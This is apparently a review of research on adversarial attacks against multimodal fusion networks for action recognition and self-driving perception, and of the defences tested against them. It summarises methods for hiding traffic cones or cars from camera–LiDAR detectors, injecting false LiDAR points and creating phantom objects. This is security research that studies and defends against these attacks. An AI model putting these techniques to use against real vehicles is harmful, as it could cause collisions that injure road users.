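In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Karren Yang and colleagues altered one of three sources and measured how accurate fusion networks remained. They believed this was the first experimental study of the problem. Earlier experiments had used blurred, missing or noisy sources, which is a milder test because random noise rarely pushes a network towards a particular mistake.

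### Three tasks with three sources each

The first task used EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 clips filmed by people wearing cameras in their kitchens. The network had to name the action in each clip using one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. It received the video frames, the sound, and a record of how each part of the picture moved from one frame to the next.

The second task was to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI street scenes. The sources were a colour image, a LiDAR depth map, and a depth map that software estimated from two camera views. The third task, based on the CMU-MOSI collection, was to predict from a reviewer's face, voice and words whether they liked a film.

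The attacker changed only one source but knew the whole network and could see the other two sources. The image attack took ten steps. Each step moved the pixels in the direction that raised the loss fastest, then trimmed any change that exceeded the budget. The budget was 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel for the kitchen videos and 16 for the street scenes. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

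The researchers attacked two ordinary backends. One averages the raw scores of three separately trained single-source models, and the other joins the features from all three sources in one network.

| Task (first, second and third source) | Backend | No attack | First altered | Second altered | Third altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (frames, motion, sound) | Average | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
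| | Joined features | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cars (image, LiDAR depth, stereo depth) | Average | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| | Joined features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Film opinions (face, voice, words) | Average | 78.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 35.5% |
| | Joined features | 79.8% | 51.2% | 56.9% | 39.5% |

The car figures are average precision, where 100 is perfect and a box counts as correct only if it fits the car closely. The film task has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Replacing one word per sentence lowered both backends' accuracy to well below that.

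On the kitchen and driving tasks, the three-source networks did not do significantly better than a single-source network under the same attack. The attacker also did not need to know how the sources were combined. Karren Yang and colleagues built attacks against a single-source classifier, then fed the altered source into the fusion networks with two clean sources. Both ordinary backends classified at most 0.5 percent of kitchen actions correctly. The attacker still had an advantage, because the single-source classifier used the same feature extractor as the fusion networks.

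### Why two clean sources did not outvote one

The averaging backend adds raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the right action is "cut onion", and each of the three sources scores it 5 points above "wash pan". To make "wash pan" win, an attacker who controls only the frames must lower the frames' margin for "cut onion" from +5 to below −10, a shift of more than 15 points.

That sounds like a lot, but an image has many pixels. Suppose the frames contain 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and changing one value by its full range shifts the lead by only 0.005. If the attacker moves every value by 8/256 in the harmful direction, the total shift is

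100,000 × 0.005 × 8/256 = 15.6 points.

The frames now favour "wash pan" by 10.6 points and the other two sources favour "cut onion" by 10, so the network outputs "wash pan", which is wrong. Each pixel value has changed by about 3 percent of its range.

The clean sources still affect the result. When the researchers attacked the averaging backend, the right verb almost never ranked first, but it remained among the top five in 48 to 64 percent of clips. The average still contained evidence for the right verb, but the attacker needed only one wrong verb to score higher.

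Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores would limit each source's contribution, much as clipping did in the worked calculation. If the two clean sources each give "cut onion" 90 percent and "wash pan" 5 percent, their combined lead is 1.7. The altered frames can reduce it by at most 1, so "cut onion" still wins. Kitchen sources are seldom that reliable, though. Networks that used only one of them named 12 to 19 percent of the actions correctly. If each clean source gives the right action 30 percent and the wrong one 10 percent, their combined lead is only 0.4, and an altered source that gives the wrong action 100 percent outweighs them both.

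Averaging held up much better in a smaller experiment with UCF-101, another collection of action videos. The researchers treated several frames of one video as separate sources and altered one of them. When they averaged the outputs, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 46.9 percent with two frames, but only from 73.5 to 67.0 percent with five. Frames of the same video show almost the same scene, so the four clean ones probably agreed more strongly than the sound and motion of a kitchen video do. This protects only against an attacker who can alter just one frame, and an attacker who controls the camera can alter all of them.

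The same experiment supports the idea that late fusion shields clean sources from an altered one. A network that joined the five frames at the start fell from 70.9 to 22.5 percent. On the film reviews, a network that mixed the sources early kept 16 to 28 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 39 to 57 percent for late fusion.

### A backend that picks the odd one out

To defend the networks, the researchers kept the part that extracts features from each source and replaced the backend that combines them. Let zᵢ be the features from source i and z the features from all k sources. The new backend has three steps.

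First, an *odd-one-out network* compares the features and gives k + 1 probabilities,

o(z) = (o₁, …, oₖ, oₖ₊₁),

where oᵢ is the probability that someone has altered source i, and oₖ₊₁ is the probability that all the sources are clean.

Next, k + 1 small networks, or branches, each combine features from a different set of sources. Branch eᵢ uses every source except source i, and the last branch, eₖ₊₁, uses all of them. With a camera, a LiDAR and a stereo depth map, three branches use two sources each and one uses all three.

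Finally, the backend weights each branch by the matching probability and adds up the results:

output = Σᵢ oᵢ(z) · eᵢ(z), for i from 1 to k + 1.

The remaining layers turn this output into a decision. If the odd-one-out network's output strongly indicates that the camera image is false, nearly all the weight goes to the branch that doesn't use that image.

Training has to teach the network both to find the altered source and to give the right answer without it. For each training example, the procedure makes one clean version and k versions with one altered source each, so a three-source example appears four times. Let z⁽ⁱ⁾ be the features when source i is altered. The training loss is

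−log oₖ₊₁(z) − Σᵢ log oᵢ(z⁽ⁱ⁾) + L(z) + Σᵢ L(z⁽ⁱ⁾),

where the sums run over the k sources and L is the ordinary loss for the task. The first two terms are small when the odd-one-out network identifies the clean version and each altered source. This needs no human labels, since the procedure knows which source it has altered. The last two terms are small when the final answers are right. The procedure computes new attacks at every step against the complete current network, including the odd-one-out part.

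The procedure leaves the feature extractors as they were after ordinary training, so for the street scenes it trains only 6.8 million of about 208 million parameters.

The weighted sum reduces the influence of a suspected source but doesn't remove it. Suppose the odd-one-out network assigns a 90 percent probability to the camera being false. The branch without the camera then gets 90 percent of the weight, and the branches that use the camera share the other 10 percent. If each branch outputs a single score, and the branch without the camera gives +5 while the attacker has pushed the others to −60, the result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5, which has the wrong sign. At 99 percent, it would be 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 60 = +4.35, which has the right sign. Unlike a median, this backend has no guarantee against a single false source, and its protection depends on how well it was trained.

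### How well it worked

The next table compares the new backend with plain averaging and with an earlier defence called gating, in which a network learns to scale each source's features up or down. The researchers trained the gating network on altered inputs too. The last column shows results for a separate network that never receives the altered source. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound because using this network requires knowing in advance which source is hostile.

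| Task and altered source | Average | Gating | Odd-one-out | Hostile source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, frames | 0.0% | 6.2% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 0.0% | 14.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 0.0% | 7.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars, image | 12.6 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR depth | 3.2 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.1 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

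Without an attack, the odd-one-out backend classified 31.4 percent of kitchen actions correctly, slightly more than either ordinary backend. For cars it scored 90.6, about three points lower than the ordinary backends, a difference the researchers consider insignificant.

They also tested a fusion layer by Kim and Ghosh, who formulated the problem of single-source robustness in 2019 but ran experiments only with non-adversarial corruptions. The layer, designed for sensor noise, was almost useless against an attacker. Even after training on adversarial examples, the version with this layer kept an average precision of only 4 to 9 for cars under attack, and its score on clean scenes fell to 71.4.

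The gating network's accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It named 22.7 percent of actions correctly when the frames were altered to attack a single-source classifier, but only 6.2 percent when they were altered to attack the gating network itself. Against the single-source attack, the odd-one-out backend scored 24.5 percent, above its supposed upper bound of 21.9 percent. Frames altered for another network evidently still held useful information, so leaving them out would have wasted it.

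To test whether the branches alone were enough, the researchers replaced the odd-one-out network with random weights. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.0 percent again on the kitchen videos and was at most 17.9 percent for cars, so for those two tasks the backend works only if it can identify the hostile source. On the film reviews, however, the network with random weights still judged 61.7 to 74.5 percent correctly under attack, compared with 66.1 to 73.2 percent for the full backend and 39.5 to 56.9 percent for ordinary joined features. Most of the improvement on that task must therefore have come from training on altered inputs.

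### The need for redundant sources

The odd-one-out network can recognise a false source only if the other sources contain overlapping information. The three sources in the street scenes do overlap, since each alone reached an average precision between 87.0 and 92.9 for cars, and using all three raised this only to 93.5. When one source was altered, the network identified it in 93.5 to 98.2 percent of cases.

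The kitchen sources overlap less. Video frames are best for recognising objects, and motion is best for recognising what someone does with them. Combining sources therefore raises accuracy, from at most 19.0 percent with one source to between 21.9 and 25.6 percent with two and 30.2 percent with all three. The odd-one-out network identified the altered source in 73.4 to 88.6 percent of clips. It was also wrong about a third of the clean clips, but accuracy on those clips didn't suffer.

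Mishra and colleagues found the same dependence in physical systems, where a system needs more sensors if no single sensor can determine its state. Even if the kitchen network identified the hostile source perfectly, its two remaining sources would together recognise fewer actions than all three, though the loss would be small for cars.

The researchers also tested a version that compares the single-source models' predictions, such as action scores, instead of their features. It identified the altered source in only 41 to 55 percent of kitchen clips. A late-fusion backend that receives only predictions is probably worse at identifying a false source than a system that can compare features, even though late fusion is better at keeping clean features uncontaminated.

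### Two hostile sources, and longer attacks

Karren Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on several sources at once, which they leave to future work along with attacks that could be carried out physically. In a three-source system, if the camera image and the LiDAR depth are both false, every branch of the backend contains at least one of them, and the odd-one-out network has no output to indicate that two sources were altered.

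A designer could add a branch for every pair of sources to leave out. With five sources and up to two of them hostile, this takes 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 branches. But adding branches would not get around the 2q + 1 rule. If two of three sources give matching false data, the clean source looks like the outlier.

This matters even when an attacker tampers with only one device, because some of the sources in these experiments come from the same device. The motion record is computed from the video frames, and the stereo depth map from camera views. The attack on the kitchen frames left the motion record unchanged, as if the attacker could reach the frames only after the system had computed the motion. Someone who alters the video earlier, or holds a printed pattern in front of the camera, could change both. For security purposes, the kitchen network therefore has only two sources, a camera and a microphone,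 and so does the street-scene network, with its cameras and LiDAR.

The ten-step attack is another reason for caution, because ADP, the diversity training for ensembles, also looked strong against ten-step attacks until longer and more varied ones reduced its accuracy to zero. In other tests, the odd-one-out researchers altered the extracted features directly and tried to force a particular wrong action, and their backend kept most of its accuracy each time. But they did not report an attack with hundreds of steps or one designed to make the odd-one-out network flag a clean source as the attacked one, so the figures in the table are better read as upper limits on what the backend can withstand.

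Adversarial training of the entire network, including the feature extractors, gave slightly better results under attack on the film reviews, 69.9 to 74.4 percent. On clean reviews it reached only 61.2 percent, against 82.0 for the odd-one-out backend. Doing worse on clean reviews than on altered ones is unusual, so a better training recipe might have reduced the drop on clean reviews.

### Experiments that favour fusion

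Wang and colleagues came to a more favourable view of ordinary fusion. They compared YOLOv4 detectors that combined camera and LiDAR data with versions that used only one of the two. Without an attack, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, ahead of the camera alone (0.322) and the LiDAR alone (0.238). When the researchers attacked one sensor, the fused detectors were still more accurate than a detector that used only that sensor.

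Early fusion withstood attacks on the full image better than late fusion did, the opposite of the result on the UCF-101 videos and the film reviews. The two methods differed little under the other kinds of attack.

Adversarial training, the most dependable defence for single image models, often backfired with learned fusion. Training the early-fusion detector against attacks on the full image lowered its accuracy on clean scenes from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, against which every version did badly. For example, a detector trained this way drew far too large a box around a car. The training also sharply reduced robustness to LiDAR attacks. A likely reason is that when only the camera input is attacked during training, the network learns to rely on the LiDAR.

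Training against attacks on both sensors at once removed some of these problems but increased robustness only slightly. It worked better when the simulated attacker could change only the area around the cars. The odd-one-out procedure avoids one of the problems by altering each source in turn, so the network can't learn that any particular source is always safe.

Nakano and colleagues tested fusion on a much simpler task, recognising a digit from a handwritten image and a recording of someone saying it. Sound was the weaker source. The smallest attack budget they tried, 0.01, cut the accuracy of a sound-only network to about 60 percent. The fusion networks stayed above 60 percent until the budget reached 0.04, even when both sources were attacked. Adding sound did not make the system easier to fool through the image.

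The result changed when both sources of the fusion networks were attacked. The fusion networks then lost more accuracy than the image-only network did when its image was attacked. Adding a source that is easy to manipulate had made the system less robust than using the image alone. The comparison favours the attacker of the fusion network, who may change two inputs by the full budget instead of one, but a real attacker gains the same advantage when a designer adds a second input that the attacker can manipulate.

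### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Wang's and Nakano's groups ask whether fusion does better than a network that has only the attacked source. That is a low bar, because such a network has no clean evidence. A stricter test is whether fusion does as well as the clean sources alone. Averaging fails this test in the street scenes, where the LiDAR and the image together reach 92.8 for cars, but averaging in an altered stereo depth map lowers the result to 3.1.

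The attacks also differ in strength. Wang's group trained their detectors against changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, while Yang's group attacked KITTI images with changes of up to 16. A clean source can make up for a small shift in the other source's score but not for a large one, so both groups could be right within their own range of attack strengths. That would fit Wang's observation that every detector did badly under strong attacks on the full image.

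The network's design also matters. Besides YOLOv4, Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD, a camera–LiDAR detector that proposes possible objects and then classifies them. They found it very vulnerable to attacks through either sensor, especially the LiDAR. AVOD uses a top-down view of the laser points, which preserves every shift the attacker makes. The YOLOv4 versions turn the points into a depth image and fill in the gaps, which smooths out part of the attack.

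Finally, the tasks differ in difficulty. With only ten digits to choose from and two sources that each identify the digit, there is a wide margin between the right answer and the others. The kitchen network has to choose among thousands of combinations of verb and noun, so an attacker can nearly always push it to a wrong one.

### A camera that can override the LiDAR

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD through the camera and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Their hiding attack lowers the detector's confidence in the most likely box around an object, then does the same to any box that takes its place until none is left. It hid 94 percent of 10,920 vehicles and 97 percent of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists that the detector had previously found.

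An appearing attack succeeded 89 percent of the time for vehicles, even though the researchers made it harder by discarding every candidate box that contained no LiDAR points. It required more than four times as much distortion as the hiding attack. Both attacks search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of Yang or Wang.

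They then made one patch meant to hide any vehicle. When pasted into the images, it hid 64 percent of vehicles, while a patch of random noise hid none.

These results are surprising because AVOD relies mainly on the LiDAR. Park and colleagues paired the camera image of one street with the LiDAR scan of another, using 600 scenes in all 360,000 combinations. The detector still correctly located 91 percent of the objects in the LiDAR scans. Although unrelated photographs hardly affected the detector, a deliberately altered one could make it miss a car that the LiDAR had scanned. A designer who measures a source's influence by swapping or removing ordinary data may therefore badly underestimate what an attacker can do with that source.

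The researchers also tried several defences on AVOD. Training it on fog, snow and other distortions made almost no difference.

| Defence | Hiding attacks that succeed | Appearing attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 89% |
| Training on fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| Kim and Ghosh's loss for single-source noise | 87% | 81% |
| The same loss with their fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
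| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer helped against invented objects, but four out of five hiding attacks still worked. Both versions of their method, and adversarial training, also made the detector less accurate on ordinary scenes.

### Cameras and radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five systems that combine a camera with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away each part of the scene is. The tests altered the data from one sensor at a time in recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset.

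These attacks need no knowledge of the network. The camera attacks used three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. Motion blur is a realistic threat because earlier research has shown that sound waves can disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The radar attacks falsified the measured distances, added ghost points or removed real ones.

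The table shows the effects of the strongest vertical motion blur and of radar distances with a 200 percent error. Higher scores are better for the two object detectors. The other three systems are measured by average depth error, so lower is better. Most systems have different starting values in the camera and radar tests, so each change is measured from the starting value in the same test.

| System | Camera blurred | Change | Radar distances falsified | Change |
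|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection score) | 0.363 → 0.272 | −25% | 0.380 → 0.365 | −4% |
| CRN (detection score) | 0.473 → 0.354 | −25% | 0.575 → 0.530 | −8% |
| RC-PDA (depth error) | 0.831 → 2.282 | +175% | 0.884 → 1.069 | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (depth error) | 2.037 → 10.421 | +412% | 2.037 → 2.307 | +13% |
| DORN (depth error) | 2.384 → 10.325 | +333% | 2.258 → 2.637 | +17% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the camera's dominance. Images are densely detailed and radar returns relatively few points, so the networks learn to depend mainly on the image. The networks also filter the radar data heavily. The object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which discards many ghost points. This filtering could also discard a genuine radar echo from a pedestrian the blurred camera missed, when the radar would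 be most useful.

The small effect of the radar attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered RADIANT's score only from 0.380 to 0.370, so RADIANT had apparently gained little from most of them. These backends check the radar against the camera but have no equivalent check on the camera. Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the reliability of both sensors and shifting weight to the radar when the camera becomes unreliable, but they have not built or tested such a system.

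The 25 percent loss may understate the damage to the two object detectors. The cars that recorded nuScenes have six cameras, and the researchers altered only the images from the front one. At the strongest setting, seven of the eight camera attacks reduced RADIANT to nearly the same score, between 0.270 and 0.272. One explanation is that the detector detected almost nothing in front of the car, and its remaining score came from the other five cameras.

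However, these tests used blurred images and ghost radar points in arbitrary places, without searching for the most harmful inputs. An attacker who optimised the radar points against a particular network might do more damage. The results also include no camera-only versions of the five systems, so they don't show whether radar reduced the harm from blur.

### Fusion and ensembles on the same task

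None of these experiments compares a fusion system with a model ensemble. The groups led by Yang, Wang and Nakano compare fusion with single-source networks, and the other two groups attack only fusion systems. So we don't know how a camera and a LiDAR with an odd-one-out backend would compare with three image detectors when an attacker alters the same camera image by the same amount.

KITTI would be a suitable dataset for testing this, since its street scenes include both camera and LiDAR data. The two systems would need similar accuracy on clean scenes and a similar number of parameters, and each would have to be tested against an attack designed for it. A second round, in which the attacker can also alter the LiDAR data, would show how much of the fusion system's advantage depends on that data being secure.

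## One attack that reaches camera and LiDAR together

Designers who count on fusion for security assume that an attacker can't corrupt the camera and the LiDAR at the same time. This seems reasonable because the usual attacks mainly affect one sensor each. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so the laser points stay almost the same. A device that sends false echoes to the LiDAR doesn't put a matching object into the camera image. Combining the two methods would require two sets of equipment and precise timing.

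Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found that they could affect both sensors at once by changing the shape of an ordinary object. Denting a traffic cone, for example, slightly shifts where the laser beams hit it and also changes its outline and shading in the camera image. The researchers tried to find a shape that would hide such an object from a self-driving car, so that the car would drive into it.

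### Two sensors with one shared input

In the earlier formula for attacks on fusion, the attacker chose a separate change for each source within reach. Here the attacker chooses only the object's shape s, and both inputs follow from it:

G(x₁(s), x₂(s)),

where x₁ is the camera image and x₂ the laser scan. This has the same form as an ensemble, with the object in place of the shared image. The attacker needs no access to either sensor's data. He does lose some freedom, because the shape that best deceives the camera model may not be the one that best deceives the LiDAR model.

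The linear model gives an idea of how much this matters. Let ρ now compare the shape changes that lower the two detectors' scores fastest. If each detector gives the object a score of +2, hiding it from both again takes a change of

2 · √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 0.6, the attacker needs a change of 2.24. At ρ = −0.5, shapes that are harder for one model to detect tend to be easier for the other, and the attacker needs a change of 4. At ρ = −1, no change hides the object from both. So a second sensor protects most against this kind of attack if its detector responds to shape very differently from the first sensor's.

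Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object. When both miss it, no rule for combining their results, including the OR rule, can detect the object.

### Hiding a traffic cone

The targets were models from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. Both systems use late fusion, with fixed rules that merge the results of a camera model and a LiDAR model. The researchers knew the models completely and searched for the shape with the lowest average value, over many positions and angles, of

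c₁(s) + c₂(s) + λ·r(s),

where c₁ and c₂ are the confidence of the camera and LiDAR models that an object is there, r is a penalty for rough surfaces, and λ sets its weight. A limit ε on how far any point of the surface could move kept the result close to the original object. The search averages over positions because the object has to stay hidden while the car approaches.

Cao and colleagues inserted the objects digitally into 100 KITTI street scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. They combined two camera models with two LiDAR models to make four pairs. The models detected the unaltered objects every time. With ε at 2 centimetres, an altered cone and an altered bench went undetected in all 100 scenes with every pair, and a child's toy car went undetected in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on the pair. The cone went undetected in 93 scenes at 1 centimetre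 and in 76 at half a centimetre.

Such small limits suggest that the two models' weaknesses did not conflict much. Ordinary damage is far less dangerous. When the researchers moved the surface points at random by about the same average distance, the cone escaped detection in only 8 scenes.

The researchers then moved from inserted objects to physical sensors and simulated driving:

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object detected | Altered object missed |
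|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into recorded scenes | camera and LiDAR | 100 of 100 scenes | 100 of 100 scenes |
| Full-size 75 cm cube on a road | LiDAR only | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone in a laboratory | camera and LiDAR | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated driving with Apollo | camera and LiDAR | 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |

The road test used an older Apollo model and covered only the LiDAR, because the team later lost access to the car. The laboratory test was done at less than a sixth of real size, with a phone camera, a small LiDAR and a road made of printed paper. The team chose the part of the paper road where the models detected the ordinary cone most reliably, at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres. With only 20 positions, the true success rate could easily be 75 percent instead of 90.

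In the simulation, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road towards the cone. It stopped for the ordinary cone every time and hit the altered one every time. According to the logs, neither model detected the altered cone in any frame. However, the runs differed only slightly, so they amount to many repetitions of one situation. None of the tests combined a full-size object, both physical sensors and a moving car.

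Several defences helped, but none stopped the attack. Smoothing the sensor data with a median filter cut the cone's success rate from 100 to 66 percent without reducing detection of the ordinary cone. Retraining one camera model with altered benches among its examples cut the bench's rate to 69 percent, while a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training only reduced it to 95 percent. The 66 percent figure is probably optimistic, because Cao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they note can get past this kind of filtering.

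All these defences try to make the individual detectors more reliable. A better backend would not have helped, because neither detector gave it any evidence of the cone.

### An object on a car's roof

An attacker can also hide a larger object by attaching something to it. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car from a detector. They optimised the object's shape and colours, and used the same object for every car in a dataset so that an attacker wouldn't need to know the scene in advance. They tested it only digitally.

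Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a neural network that combines camera and LiDAR features before detecting objects. Cao and colleagues had not tested this kind of learned fusion. Tu and colleagues optimised the roof object against the network's LiDAR branch, its image branch or both. In each case they inserted the finished object into both sensors' data, as a physical object would appear. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the detector missed once the object was added. XENITH is a driving dataset from North American cities.

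| Detector | What the object was optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | nothing (random shape and colours) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | image branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |

These rates are much lower than those for the traffic cone. One object had to work on every car in every scene, and most of the car's body remained in view of both sensors.

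Fusion helped against an attacker who considered only the LiDAR. On KITTI, an object optimised against the LiDAR alone hid 31.9 percent of cars from the LiDAR-only detector but 8.0 percent from the fused one. This advantage disappeared when the attacker also considered the camera. Tu and colleagues conclude that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable, but their data support this only in part. Adding images nearly doubled the share of hidden cars on XENITH, but the difference on KITTI was less than one percentage point. The image was still the weak point, since optimising against it alone worked almost as well on XENITH as optimising against both inputs.

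Adversarial training worked much better here than it had for Cao's group. On XENITH it reduced the share of hidden cars from 43.2 to 7.8 percent, and adding a step that filters the image features reduced it to 3.6 percent. Average precision on ordinary scenes fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. A single object meant to work everywhere may be easier to train against than a shape tailored to one road and one pair of models. Tu and colleagues warn that the training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

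The roof object also caused the detector to report cars that did not exist, and the same defences were less effective against these. The share of attacks that produced at least one false car fell only from 11.8 to 7.5 percent. Some of the false cars appeared far behind the object. This happens because the network matches each laser point with the image pixel in the same direction. Things tens of metres apart on the road can be a few pixels apart in the image, so a small matching error can attach the object's deceptive features to laser points far away. Such errors occur even without an attack, because the camera captures its image almost instantly while the LiDAR takes time to turn.

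### False laser points in line with a real car

A camera measures the direction of an object much better than its distance. All the points that fall within one box in the image lie inside a pyramid that widens with distance from the camera. Cut off at the near and far ends, this pyramid is called a *frustum*. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues used it for an attack on camera–LiDAR fusion in 2022. (Hallyburton and Pajic, who later built the trust estimator MATE, both worked on it.)

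In a *frustum attack*, the attacker adds false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. This is a single-source attack because the attacker doesn't alter the camera data. A backend that checks the image for a matching object will find one, because the real object is visible in that direction.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres ahead, so it spans about 1.8/20 = 0.09 radians in the image. False LiDAR points at 30 metres within that angle fall inside the same image box, so a check that only compares directions accepts them. If the system uses the false distance, it will brake too late.

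A stricter check could also compare sizes. At 30 metres, a car would have to be 2.7 metres wide to fill the box. If the system assumes that cars are between 1.6 and 2.1 metres wide, it can rule out any distance below about 18 metres or above about 23. The attacker can still choose any distance within that 5-metre range, and the range grows as the real car gets farther away.

Another check needs only the LiDAR. A laser beam that hits a solid car can't also return from a point 10 metres behind it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes the frustum attack's data as physically implausible, even though they suggest a plausible type of object. Testing whether a real object could produce such a scan might therefore catch an attack that a comparison with the camera misses.

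Comparing two sensors can reveal false data only about properties that both measure. Camera and LiDAR both measure an object's direction and, less exactly, its size and type. A radar, or a second camera some distance from the first, would add a separate measurement of distance. Without either, the backend has to accept the LiDAR's distance or reject it using something other than camera data.

### A phantom in the image and the laser scan

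Khan and Hasan studied an attacker who makes both sensors register the same non-existent object. The attacker would project a pattern for the camera and inject matching false returns into the LiDAR. They simulated a successful attack without building or testing the equipment. To do this, they pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into KITTI images and added a matching group of laser points at the corresponding place in the scan.

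An attempt counted as successful if the detector reported an object of the right type, in the right place, with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5 percent. The rate was 88 percent for cars and 83 percent for pedestrians. The average confidence for successful pedestrian phantoms was 0.56, not far above the threshold.

Khan and Hasan present this as evidence that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion, but it's unclear whether the detector used the camera at all. They tested a pre-trained model based on PointPillars, which in its usual form takes only laser points as input. Their 2026 review of attacks on vehicle perception, written with Islam, lists PointPillars among LiDAR-only methods.

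The *Cross-Modal Phantom* paper describes a fusion design that attaches image features to each laser point before PointPillars processes the points. But it doesn't name a network that supplied the image features, and its results mention only a pre-trained PointPillars model. If that model did not use the images, pasting a pedestrian into them had no effect on the outcome.

Khan and Hasan do not report testing the false laser points and the altered image separately, so it is unclear whether the attack's success depended on the two sensors agreeing. A LiDAR-only baseline would have settled this. If the false points alone had also succeeded in 85.5 percent of scenes, the experiment would provide no evidence about fusion, whereas a 30 percent success rate would have shown that the agreement between the sensors was important.

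The simulation method also makes a high rate unsurprising. The phantoms were modelled on cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes, objects that PointPillars is designed to detect. The 85.5 percent may mainly measure how well PointPillars recognises a realistic group of laser points in a new place.

A two-sensor system would certainly find it hard to reject a false object that appears perfectly in both sensors. No experiment is needed to show this, because the same readings have two possible explanations. How often an attacker could produce such an object on a road is still unknown, and the simulation assumes that he has succeeded.

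### Earlier frames as further evidence

Many detectors also use measurements from the last few moments. This could help against an attacker who deceives the sensors only briefly, since the earlier data would still be clean. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined the case where the altered object has been standing on the road all along.

The researchers digitally inserted a traffic cone into recorded drives from nuScenes. They altered its colours for each of three detectors, and also its shape for the two that use LiDAR. Those two, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, are learned fusion networks that use six current camera images, the current LiDAR scan and nine or ten earlier scans. The third, BEVFormer, uses only cameras and keeps a memory of earlier frames. The researchers simulated each earlier frame from the car's position at that time. The attack succeeded if it lowered the detector's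 confidence in the cone from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

The attack succeeded in 80.7 percent of cases against BEVFusion and in every case against DeepInteraction when it altered both colours and shape. When it altered only colours, it succeeded in 85.5 percent of cases against BEVFormer.

Cui and colleagues also rebuilt the 2021 attack, which changes only the shape, and tested it on the same detectors. It succeeded in 72.5 percent of cases against DeepInteraction but only 3.0 percent against BEVFusion. The low figure favors BEVFusion, but it doesn't contradict the original results. The rebuilt attack had to find one shape per detector that worked in all the recorded drives, and a team other than Cao's had adapted it to networks it wasn't designed for. A specialist in the older attack might have tuned it better.

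To find out how much each sensor mattered, the researchers replaced the ordinary cone with the altered one in only one sensor's data. The table shows the average confidence in the cone.

| Where the altered cone appears | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Front camera image only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Current and earlier LiDAR scans only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

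The camera image alone caused DeepInteraction to miss the cone, although eleven clean LiDAR scans contained it. AVOD had also been vulnerable to attacks through the camera. BEVFusion depended more on the LiDAR, and attacking both sensors lowered its confidence further than attacking either one alone. So attacking both sensors is necessary against some fusion networks but hardly necessary against others.

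The earlier scans helped BEVFusion detect an ordinary cone but not the altered one. Its average confidence in the ordinary cone was 0.33 when the cone appeared only in the current scan and 0.44 when it also appeared in the earlier ones. For the altered cone, the figures were 0.19 and 0.18.

Clean earlier frames gave BEVFormer some protection. The attack succeeded in 71 percent of cases when the earlier frames showed an ordinary cone and only the current frame showed the altered one, compared with 86 percent when the earlier frames showed the altered cone too. But an altered cone on a road is altered from the moment it comes into view, so the car has no clean earlier frames of it.

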